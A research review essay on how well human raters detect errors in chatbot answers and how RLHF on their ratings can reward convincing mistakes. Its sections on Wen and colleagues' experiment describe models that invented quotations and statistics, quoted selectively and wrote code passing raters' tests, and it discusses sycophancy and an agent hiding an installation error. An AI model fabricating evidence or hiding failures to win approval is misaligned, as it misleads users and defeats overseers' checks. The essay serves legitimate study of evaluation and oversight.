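Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's labels are an imperfect standard. They designed the study, expected assertive answers to hide errors, and could recognise an assertive tone. They are language researchers, not specialists in the subjects of the answers, and they report no measure of agreement among themselves. They acknowledge that their labels are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". Their code repository, *human-feedback-paper*, shows that they used a different labelling form from the raters. It also contains the individual ratings, so other researchers could check the answers again.

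The sample was also small. The percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25% for the cautious style and from 15% to 37% for the assertive style. The assertive style may therefore not have a higher error rate.

The central finding, that assertive wording hides errors from raters, is better supported. Even 15% is far above the 2.2% that raters reported for assertive answers. A stricter definition of error would raise the authors' figures for every style, but it would not explain why raters reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive.

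### Why assertive answers score well

Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Different people rated quality and assertiveness, so their correlation does not come from individual raters giving an answer similar marks for both.

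This correlation still does not show that an assertive tone raises scores. A good answer may sound assertive because it is specific and complete. A third factor may also affect both: a model that has little information about sloe gin will probably write an answer that is both hesitant and unhelpful. The hidden instructions offer some evidence about cause, since the researchers chose the tone. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than standard ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also made answers less useful, so its effect on scores can't be attributed to tone alone.

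Command 52B's answers sounded less assertive than Llama 2's answers with the same quality score, which suggests that an answer can please raters without sounding so sure. Developers train models on such scores, so it matters whether assertiveness itself raises them.

Research on other features of style is a reason for caution. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, people slightly disliked the changes (correlation −0.12). The study did not test assertiveness, but it shows that raters do not reward every superficial feature when it varies alone.

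### Later tests of confident wording

Park and colleagues came closer to isolating tone. They randomly gave each explanation hedged, neutral or confident wording by changing only a few words, such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The wording hardly affected their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

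These averages appear to include the sound explanations, because the average for faulty ones alone was about 58%, so part of the drop may come from people wrongly flagging fewer sound explanations. But the effect was largest for explanations with a missing step, so confident wording probably did lead people to miss real errors. The participants were judging moral reasoning about a picture in front of them rather than checking facts about the world.

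Hedges help readers most when they mark answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read records of a puzzle task and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a move was to be correct. They rated correct and wrong moves almost identically when the messages were generic, but rated correct moves 27.7 points higher than wrong ones when the messages were hedged. Detailed messages without hedges produced a gap of 16.8 points, so detail may account for part of the improvement.

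Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that participants overestimated the accuracy of ordinary model answers to exam and trivia questions, but did so less when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, note that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so removing words like "definitely" would not be enough to prevent overreliance. Most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were worded plainly. The effect of a hedge also depends on the language, since bilingual participants were more likely to ignore expressions of uncertainty in Japanese than in English.

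### Medical experts and laypeople

Raters who know the subject should depend less on tone. *MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 30 people with medical education and 30 without it judged 500 answers to health questions. GPT-3.5 wrote the hallucinated answers on instruction. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, about two and a half minutes per answer.

The paper reports accuracy and average recall, which is the mean of the share of hallucinated answers rejected and the share of sound answers accepted. If the 500 answers had the same mix as the full dataset, these figures imply the approximate error rates below.

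| Source of questions | Raters | Accuracy | False acceptance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (health articles) | Experts | 81% | 22% | 10% |
| | Laypeople | 67% | 41% | 9% |
| MedicationQA (consumer questions about drugs) | Experts | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| | Laypeople | 58% | 45% | 33% |
| LiveQA (consumer health questions) | Experts | 59% | 40% | 44% |
| | Laypeople | 51% | 53% | 39% |

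On the HealthQA questions, laypeople accepted nearly twice as many hallucinated answers as experts did. The two groups raised false alarms at about the same rate, so the experts were better at finding errors, not just more suspicious. On LiveQA, even the experts did little better than chance.

Accuracy is hard to interpret here because about 74% of the answers in the dataset were hallucinated. A rater who rejected every answer would have been more accurate than the laypeople on all three sets of questions and the experts on two. Real chatbot answers contain far fewer errors, so these accuracy figures would not apply to ordinary rating work.

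The gold labels are also doubtful, because they record what the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write. One answer labelled as a hallucination, to a question about using hydrogen peroxide drops with a broken eardrum, reads: "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." That is vague but not false. The paper reports, in support of the labels, that the experts agreed with them at a kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, so it can't be higher than the plain percentage of agreement. The experts matched the labels on at most 81% of answers in any of the three sets, so the 0.83 must measure something else, which the paper does not explain.

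The experts' advantage over the laypeople may come partly from looking things up. When asked how they had spotted hallucinations, the experts said they used both their own knowledge and medical websites such as UpToDate and the NHS site. The paper does not report whether the laypeople looked anything up.

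## Does training on human ratings teach models to mislead?

Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors in confident answers than in cautious ones, and developers train reward models on such ratings. RLHF could therefore make a chatbot better at winning approval without making it more accurate. Simple numbers can illustrate this argument, but showing that it happens in practice is harder, and the best-known attempt had serious faults.

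### How ratings can reward convincing errors

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, with a plain correct answer or a convincing wrong one, and gives the wrong one 20% of the time. If raters who see both pick the wrong one 73% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will score it one point higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what ideal training does with such scores. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In this example,

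share of wrong answers after training = 0.2e^β / (0.2e^β + 0.8).

Training with β = 1 doubles the share of wrong answers from 20% to 40%, and training with β = 2 raises it to 65%, although the ratings are the same in both cases. If raters had preferred the correct answer by the same margin, training with β = 1 would have cut the share to 8%. The result also depends on how often the model gave the wrong answer before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 on the original ratings would raise that to just 2.7%.

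Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. For each factual question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement with the user's error became more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, but the formula applies to any feature of an answer that raters reward, including invented evidence.

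Raters are especially likely to reward the wrong behavior when they can't see all the evidence. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can hide the error message if the installation fails. A rater who sees no error and doesn't suspect a hidden one will probably assume the installation worked, so hiding the message earns a better rating than showing it.

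### An experiment with the source text at hand

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on people. In their main task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story or article, then wrote a short argument for its choice. The questions came from *QuALITY*, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). The researchers trained the model by RLHF, using either a reward model specific to this task or one trained on 38,716 general comparisons of chatbot answers.

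Then 35 raters judged arguments that the model had written before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. All were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers had screened out candidates who blindly agreed with the model in a trial round. In a second task, ten students with Python experience judged whether programs were correct, and could run them on their own test cases.

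| Task and reward | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF, but the answers were not correct more often. With the general reward model, about 52% were correct before training and 50% after, which is the score expected from guessing randomly between the two options. At those rates, raters accepted about 22 wrong answers in every hundred before RLHF and 35 after.

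The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, so a few gullible raters do not explain the change. The raters also kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correct answers alone. It became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less.

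### How wrong answers won approval

The model invented evidence even before RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes began an argument defending one answer and ended it defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible.

One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The model defended the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including named researchers and estimates of the economic benefit to Britain and Australia. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated, but the rater agreed with the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

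In other cases the model selectively quoted real fragments of the text. When asked whether the Belphins in a science fiction story were robots or aliens, it wrongly chose aliens and quoted lines that seemed to support this, which the rater accepted as sufficient evidence. A rater can catch an invented quotation by searching for it in the passage, but has to read the surrounding text to find out whether a real quotation supports the answer.

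The programs followed a similar pattern. Wrong programs that the model wrote before RLHF typically failed a rater's first test, while those it wrote afterward could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. One of the later programs passed four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests.

### Missing stories in the training set-up

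*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this work. When the researchers reran the reading experiment with the original code, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original study's pre-RLHF model also gave mostly one letter, answering B to 88.5% of questions.

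Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing information. The code cut each story to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), whereas the average passage in QuALITY has 5,159. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. A model trained this way can do little better than guess and write a persuasive justification, which would explain why its accuracy stayed at chance.

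They then repaired the set-up for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. (Their appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70%, without explaining the different starting point.)

In another run, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but removed the stories. Accuracy was barely above chance, so the stories clearly accounted for much of the improvement. However, the pattern they had set out to explain, in which accuracy fell as the reward increased, did not return. The newer model or the new instructions had apparently already removed it, which weakens their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible.

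A larger gap in the critique, which its authors acknowledge, is that they did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many of the repaired model's wrong answers would have fooled raters. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. But even if false acceptance had again risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, raters would have accepted fewer wrong answers overall, about 20 in every hundred answers instead of 24, because the model made fewer mistakes.

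Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the model with the task-specific reward, and they examined the programming task only in part. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They doubt that this explains most of the programming result, so that result is more reliable than the reading result. But it is not evidence about human ratings, because the reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem. It suggests that training against a weak automatic check can produce faulty programs that people also fail to catch.

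### The original authors' reply

The first version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, includes a reply from the original authors. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. The experiment was a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a problem in order to study it. They say they neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they stand by calling the deception unintended.

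They also argue that the set-up is realistic because real raters do not have time to check a long article for every answer, and leaving the story out of the reward model's input simulates this. Popular training software often shortens texts, and many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

The original paper describes its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and, according to Chandna and colleagues, never mentions the missing text, so a reader would take the results as evidence about ordinary practice. The reply also cites earlier experiments in which judges could not read the story, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). But the judges in that study had a tool that marked which quotations came from the story, and in some conditions they heard from two AI debaters on opposite sides. Greater persuasiveness raised accuracy when there were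 two debaters, but when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, it lowered the accuracy of AI judges because advisers defending wrong answers gained the most.

The reply is more convincing on the narrower point that a rater who judges a factual claim without looking it up is in a similar position to a reward model that isn't given the story. Both can reward only what sounds right. Raters usually know something about the subject, so the experiment is an extreme case, but it is still reasonable evidence of what may happen when nobody checks the answers that training rewards.

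### Why having the passage was not enough

Wen and colleagues did not show that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, but it still could. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already led commercial systems trained on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied training on user feedback, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their results may not apply to paid raters, who follow instructions and have different motives from users.

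Wen and colleagues also found that, even before RLHF, raters accepted over 40% of wrong answers, not far below the 50% that a coin toss would have produced. The faults in training do not affect this finding. The raters made these errors even though they were selected readers with access to the source text, and the arguments came from a small model that had probably received only the beginning of most stories.

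The most likely reason is lack of time. Pang and colleagues had people answer the same kind of four-option question with and without a time limit. With no limit, the majority answer of three people was right 93.5% of the time. When readers had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more to answer, the majority failed to find the right answer to half of the questions. That result is partly due to the design, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers would get wrong. But both conditions used the same text and differed only in how long readers had with it.

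Three minutes, though much longer than 45 seconds, is still far too short to read the passage. The average passage has nearly 4,000 words, so a rater would have to read about 1,300 words a minute. Keyword searches help only when the answer lies in one place. For 81% of the harder questions, Pang and colleagues' readers said they needed at least a long paragraph or two of context to answer. Wen and colleagues' raters therefore had to look for relevant lines, and the argument they were judging pointed them to lines that favoured its answer.

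Raters who check a chatbot's claims on the web face some of the same problems. They still have to decide which claims to check, find a reliable page, and read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim. Some claims, such as the year the Forth Bridge joined UNESCO's list, are easier to check than an answer to a question about a whole story. Others depend on context that a search result leaves out. An experiment that allows raters to search may therefore reveal little about how much searching helps unless it records whether they searched, how long they spent, and what they read.

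## Three ways of letting raters check facts: LaMDA, WebGPT and CriticEval

Developers who want raters to check facts have to decide who finds the evidence and what raters do with it. In Google's LaMDA project, raters searched for evidence themselves and rewrote the model's statements. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, the model collected quotations, and raters judged whether those quotations supported its answers. For CriticEval, a later test of AI critics, researchers urged raters to search the web while correcting reviews that GPT-4 had drafted. LaMDA and WebGPT date from 2021 and 2022 and are obsolete as chatbots, but developers still have to choose between these methods.

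An invented example shows how the designs differ. A user asks a chatbot whether the tram in the town of Eskerby has been a success, and the answer makes four claims.

| Claim | Evidence on the web | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 2009. | The council's website gives the same year. | True |
| It has cut car traffic in the town centre. | A council report records a 12% fall in the first year and, two pages later, a return to the old level by the third. | False |
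| It is the steepest tram line in Europe. | The claim appears on a travel blog, but an engineering survey lists steeper lines. | False |
| Its designer drew the first route on a napkin. | None | False (the chatbot made it up) |

### LaMDA: raters search and rewrite

LaMDA was a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had raters chat with the model or read earlier chats. Raters decided whether each statement made a claim that might need an outside source. They didn't need to check common-sense claims or claims about the character the model was playing. They researched all other claims by typing queries into a tool that combined a search system, a calculator and a translator. The search system returned short snippets of text, with web addresses for those from the open web. Raters could then rewrite the statement to fit the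 evidence and cite the address.

The model was trained on about 40,000 turns of conversation collected in this way. It learned to turn its own draft into a search query and then correct the draft using the result. For example, given a draft that said the tennis player Rafael Nadal was 31 and a snippet that gave his age as 35, it learned to write 35. Raters also labelled queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect in another 9,000 turns.

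One of the researchers asked the trained model about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. Its draft said she had inspired Joan Miró, but she held no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, after Miró's active years (1918 to the late 1960s). The model searched for the two names together and found no link. This did not show that the claim was false, but the model replaced it with one about her earlier practice of Japanese flower arrangement.

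A rater working this way on the tram answer would confirm the opening date and delete the napkin story. The rater might keep the claim about traffic after seeing a snippet with the 12% figure. The rater would be most likely to miss the false claim about steepness, because a search for "steepest tram line in Europe" would probably bring up the blog that uses those words. If the rater trusted the blog, the rewritten answer would repeat the false claim with a citation.

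Three raters judged each of 784 responses from the finished model, and the majority verdict counted. Raters were instructed to verify "each and every factual claim" with a search tool, and to answer "No" if any information was not the general consensus in the search results or if a link did not open. They were to answer "Not Sure" if they could not verify information objectively or if sources disputed it.

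Thoppilan and colleagues call the resulting measure groundedness. It covers only responses that make claims about the outside world, and it is the share of those that authoritative sources can support. LaMDA scored 73.2%, and it cited a source in 65% of the responses that needed one. The researchers did not study how the raters disagreed with one another, and they made only limited efforts to compare the raters' work with that of experts. They describe collecting such data as expensive and time consuming.

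The LaMDA paper compared replies written by people with and without the search tool, but it did not make the same comparison for raters. Writers' claims were well supported more often when they had the tool. This is evidence that search helps people write sourced statements, which is a different task from finding errors in someone else's writing.

### WebGPT: the model supplies the evidence

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could search Bing, follow links, scroll through pages and copy passages. It then wrote an answer based on them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with the passages it quoted, and chose the better one.

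Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, did not require raters to do their own research because they thought it would be "difficult and subjective". Many claims are technical or vague, and checking them often takes expertise even with a search engine. They argue that deciding whether a passage supports a claim is easier, and that researchers can write clearer rules for it. They expected raters to agree more often as a result, which would make each rating more useful for training. Readers could also follow up the sources.

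In the full procedure, the rater read an answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. After doing the same for the other answer, the rater compared the two on several criteria and gave an overall preference. The most important criterion for the overall preference was whether an answer contained unsupported information.

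For most of the project, however, raters had to complete all these steps in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, everything except the overall preference was optional. Training used only that preference, so a rater's verdict on a single claim affected the model only if it changed which answer the rater chose.

The researchers collected 21,548 comparisons, which took about ten minutes each on average, or roughly 3,600 hours in total. They paid by the hour, so raters did not lose money by reading carefully. Most of the 56 raters had a university degree, and the five most active supplied about half of the data. Pairs of raters agreed on 73% of comparisons, compared with about half if they had chosen at random. This was agreement on overall preference, not on whether a claim had support. The paper gives no agreement rate for raters who did their own research, so it does not test the argument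 that quotations make raters agree more.

The weakness of this design is that the model chooses what the rater sees. For the tram answer, the model could quote the council report's sentence about the 12% fall in traffic. The source is reliable and the sentence fits the claim, so a conscientious rater would mark the claim as supported without seeing the later figure. The same rater would mark the napkin story as unsupported because it has no quotation. They would also catch the claim about steepness if they recognised the blog as a poor source.

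Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. They suggest training models to look for evidence on both sides of a question. WebGPT already had a problem with poor sources. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it relied on an unreliable page and answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

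That question came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. On the Reddit questions, raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and rated the two about equally for factual accuracy. The researchers believed WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 on these questions, but they did not test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

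In a separate evaluation, the researchers removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters to compare these answers with the most popular Reddit answers. The researchers asked the raters to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious to them. The raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. Comparing this figure with the 56% can't show which method catches more errors, because the raters, the instructions and the competing answers were all different.

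### CriticEval: raters correct a draft and are urged to search

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how well AI models criticise other models' answers by comparing their critiques with good ones. To produce the good critiques, GPT-4 drafted a score and a written critique for each answer, and raters corrected them. GPT-4 sometimes invented facts or overlooked errors, so for general chat and question answering the researchers "strongly urge" raters to verify facts by searching the internet. Under the scoring guide, raters were to mark down answers that contained factual errors.

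One answer recommended "In the Mood" and "King of the Jazz Band" as music from the 1920s. According to the corrected critique, the first is wrong because Glenn Miller recorded it in 1939, a date anyone can check in seconds, and the second is wrong because no song with that title is known.

Three to five raters, paid about $5.69 an hour, judged each score. The researchers inspected 5% of the work and sent it back if it contained too many errors. They estimate that writing all 3,608 critiques from scratch would have cost nearly $29,000 and taken 1,350 hours, or about 22 minutes each. They used drafts to reduce this cost and because people who wrote critiques unaided in a trial sometimes missed obvious or serious problems.

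The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.79, which suggests solid agreement, but some of that agreement may come from several raters leaving the same draft unchanged. All the raters started from GPT-4's drafts, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts inevitably influenced them on open-ended tasks such as chat and question answering. Lan and colleagues had urged raters to search for these same tasks.

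Suppose GPT-4's draft praises the tram answer for its detail and lists no errors. A rater who opens the council report and keeps reading will discover that traffic returned to its old level, and one who looks beyond the blog may find the engineering survey. CriticEval's raters therefore had a better chance of catching both errors than someone who saw only snippets or chosen quotations. The napkin story is harder because the guide penalises factual errors, and a rater who finds nothing about a napkin cannot show that the story is false. It is easiest to leave the draft's praise in place.

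CriticEval's purpose was to test AI critics, so it does not reveal how much searching improved the raters' work.

### Why a supported claim can be false

A source supports a claim if a careful reader, assuming the source is right, would conclude that the claim is true. Whether the claim is true is a separate matter. The travel blog supports the false claim that Eskerby's tram is the steepest in Europe. The claim that the line opened in 2009 would still be true if the chatbot had cited a page about buses that didn't support it.

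Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding an answer in known sources does not guarantee that it is accurate, but it does let readers judge the answer by its source. To decide whether a supported answer is true, a rater also has to ask whether the source is reliable and whether other evidence contradicts it. WebGPT's raters had to consider reliability but did not have to look for contrary evidence.

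Agreement between raters does not show that a claim is true. Ten people who read the quoted sentence about a 12% fall in traffic may all correctly say that it supports the claim. But their verdict would be a poor gold label for truth, because using it would penalize a more thorough rater who found the later figure.

### When a search finds nothing

LaMDA's instructions left this case unclear. A rater who found no trace of the napkin could answer "No", because the story was not the general consensus in the search results, or "Not Sure", because nobody could verify it. In a small experiment on leading questions, Nakano and colleagues checked WebGPT's answers themselves and counted an answer as inaccurate if more than about 25% of its central or specific claims could not be easily verified. If the napkin story were the only claim they could not verify, the tram answer would be right at that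 limit.

How much a failed search reveals depends on whether a true claim of that kind would have left a trace. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before anyone searches. Let *t* be the chance of finding nothing either way if it is true, and *f* the chance of finding nothing if it is false. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

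Suppose *p* is 80% and *f* is 90% (all the figures here are invented). Almost every well-known song has a web page, so *t* might be 5% for a song title, and a failed search would cut the probability that the song exists from 80% to 18%. Few people write about what a tram designer sketched on, so *t* might be 70% for the napkin story, and a failed search would lower its probability only to 76%. Rejecting "King of the Jazz Band" was therefore reasonable, but a rater who rejected every anecdote without a web page would reject many true ones.

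The safest label for such a claim is "no evidence found", kept separate from "false" and recorded with the queries the rater tried. Researchers can then show how much their results depend on these cases. If raters confirm 80 of 100 claims, refute 8 and find nothing on 12, the error rate is between 8% and 20%, provided the other verdicts are right.

Developers still have to decide how training should treat the 12. Counting them as false will teach the model to avoid claims that nobody has documented, including some true ones. But if they count as acceptable, the model isn't penalised for inventing details that nobody can check. A middle course is to penalise an untraceable claim less than a refuted one, and not at all if the answer makes clear that the claim is uncertain.

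### How commercial raters work

WebGPT's raters had ten minutes, hourly pay and a detailed procedure. Commercial raters may have much less, although most of what is publicly known about their conditions comes from leaked documents and workers' accounts.

In 2023, raters for Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. In three minutes, a rater would have 45 seconds for each of the four claims about the tram, including time to read the answer. In some cases Google's guidelines asked for a grade based on "current knowledge or quick web search" and stated, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." A rater who accepted the travel blog's claim after one search would have been following those instructions.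 These figures may not describe Google's practice in 2026.

In December 2024, Google told its Gemini raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic not to skip questions outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which cites guidance seen by TechCrunch. The raters had previously been able to skip a question if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* notes that they judge truthfulness among other qualities. Search can make up for some missing knowledge, but a rater with no medical training may not be able to tell a sound medical page from a poor one.

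Complaints about such work extend beyond Google. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems. Unclear metrics matter for fact-checking because raters have little reason to spend time checking carefully if they don't know whether anyone rewards it.

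OpenAI also relies on large numbers of people. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) compares them with the thousands of raters who assess Google's search and AI results. According to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts, and several reportedly lost their jobs after using AI tools. A rater under time pressure can save several minutes by asking a chatbot whether an answer is correct. But the chatbot may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer, and the developer would then record the chatbot's verdict as a human judgement.

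## A randomised experiment on web search and hallucination detection

The developers of LaMDA, WebGPT and CriticEval made fact-checking part of rating work but did not compare raters who searched with raters who did not. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Catch Me if You Search*, randomly assigning 560 people to judge chatbot answers with no search results, with three fixed Google results, or after searching for themselves. Random assignment matters because people who choose to look things up may also be more careful readers, who would probably catch more errors even without a search engine.

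### The answers and the three conditions

Each participant read nine questions with answers and rated the accuracy of each answer on a five-point scale. The experiment used 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Three language models wrote three kinds of answer: true, slightly false ("minor hallucinations") and grossly false ("major hallucinations").

The grades come from the group's earlier experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). One question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The true answer was white, the slightly false one was pale violet, and the grossly false one was neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Another question was how Napoleon's height compared with that of other men of his time. The true answer put him at about 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average. The slightly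 false one put him at 5 feet 4 inches, "notably shorter" than average, and the grossly false one at 7 feet 2 inches.

Writing true and false answers to the same question keeps differences in topic from skewing the comparison. If the false answers had all been about medicine and the true ones about geography, raters might have scored the false ones lower because they were cautious about medicine.

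Participants who did their own searching started with a query the researchers had already typed in. They left it unchanged 97% of the time, so their main choice was which results to read and how closely. Only 67% of their screenshots of the results were usable, so what the other searches returned is unknown. About half of the results included an AI-written answer, which means some participants were partly checking one AI against another.

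### Why the gap between true and false answers matters most

The table shows how far the average rating of true answers exceeded that of slightly false ones, and which ratings moved.

| Condition | Gap between true and slightly false answers | True answers, compared with no search | Slightly false answers, compared with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.32 points | | |
| Three fixed results | 0.62 points | No increase | Lower |
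| Own search | 0.74 points | Higher | Lower |

Fixed search results nearly doubled the gap, and participants' own searches made it 2.3 times as large. Both kinds of search also lowered ratings of grossly false answers.

The gap between the average ratings of true and false answers is more informative than the average rating of false answers alone, which can fall simply because people become more suspicious. Suppose participants rate true answers 4.0 and slightly false ones 3.7, and an instruction to be sceptical lowers every rating by half a point. The false answers now average 3.2, which looks like better detection, but the true ones average 3.5, so the gap is still 0.3 and participants are no better at telling the two apart.

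The average rating of true answers has the opposite weakness, because it rises if people become more trusting. The gap between the two average ratings also cancels out differences in how people use the scale, since a generous participant rates both kinds of answer higher.

In this experiment, web search helped participants distinguish false answers from true ones, rather than just making them more suspicious of every answer. The fixed search results lowered belief in false answers without generally lowering belief in true ones. When participants ran their own searches, belief in false answers fell and belief in true answers rose.

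A rough calculation shows what these gaps might mean for the preference ratings that train reward models. Suppose a rater sees a true answer and a slightly false one and picks whichever seems more accurate. If the ratings of both follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and their averages differ by *g*, the rater will pick the true answer with probability

Φ(*g* / (*s*√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With an assumed standard deviation of 1.2 points, the rater would pick the true answer 57% of the time without search, 64% with fixed results, and 67% after searching. Wrong choices would fall from 43 to 33 in every hundred. That is a worthwhile improvement in training data, but a third of the choices would still reward the false answer. The calculation treats the two ratings as independent, and raters who see two conflicting answers side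 by side may do better because the conflict tells them what to check.

### Why slightly false answers stayed above the midpoint

Even with search, raters gave slightly false answers an average score above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Missing evidence was not the main reason, since about 91% of the sets of search results contained a correct answer to the question.

Some participants probably didn't read the results closely, or read them and missed the conflict. A person skimming a page about the sun's colour may notice only that it covers the same topic as the answer, even though a pale violet sun and a white sun are easy to tell apart once someone compares them.

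However, a rating above 3 is not always a mistake. The slightly false answer about Napoleon gets his height wrong by 2.5 inches and exaggerates how short he was. Someone who knew this might still consider the answer closer to accurate than inaccurate and give it a 3 or even a 4. Participants gave one rating for the whole answer, so the ratings don't show whether someone missed the error or found it and thought it small. Asking participants to mark the false words would have separated these two cases.

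Search results can also contain the right answer without exposing every error. The slightly false Napoleon answer adds that people called him "The Little Corporal" because of his stature. A page that gives his height contradicts the first part of the answer but may not mention the nickname. The 91% is therefore an upper limit on how often participants had evidence against the altered details, unless some pages without the correct answer contradicted one of them.

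### Only participants' own searches raised belief in true answers

Good evidence should raise people's confidence in true statements and lower it in false ones. Participants who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the other two groups did. Three fixed search results lowered participants' ratings of false answers but did not raise their ratings of true ones.

Nahar and colleagues' experiment does not settle why a live search helped more than three results did. Better queries are probably not the reason, because almost everyone kept the query they were given. A more likely explanation is that a live results page offers more than three results do. It may include an AI-written answer that states the fact directly, and a participant who sees the chatbot's answer repeated there has an immediate reason to believe it. If so, the benefit came from the page and had little to do with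 who ran the search.

Effort may also have played a part, since people may trust something they have looked up more than something a researcher hands them. The three fixed search results beside every answer may also have hinted to participants that the answers needed checking. That suspicion could have cancelled out the reassurance the results provided for true answers.

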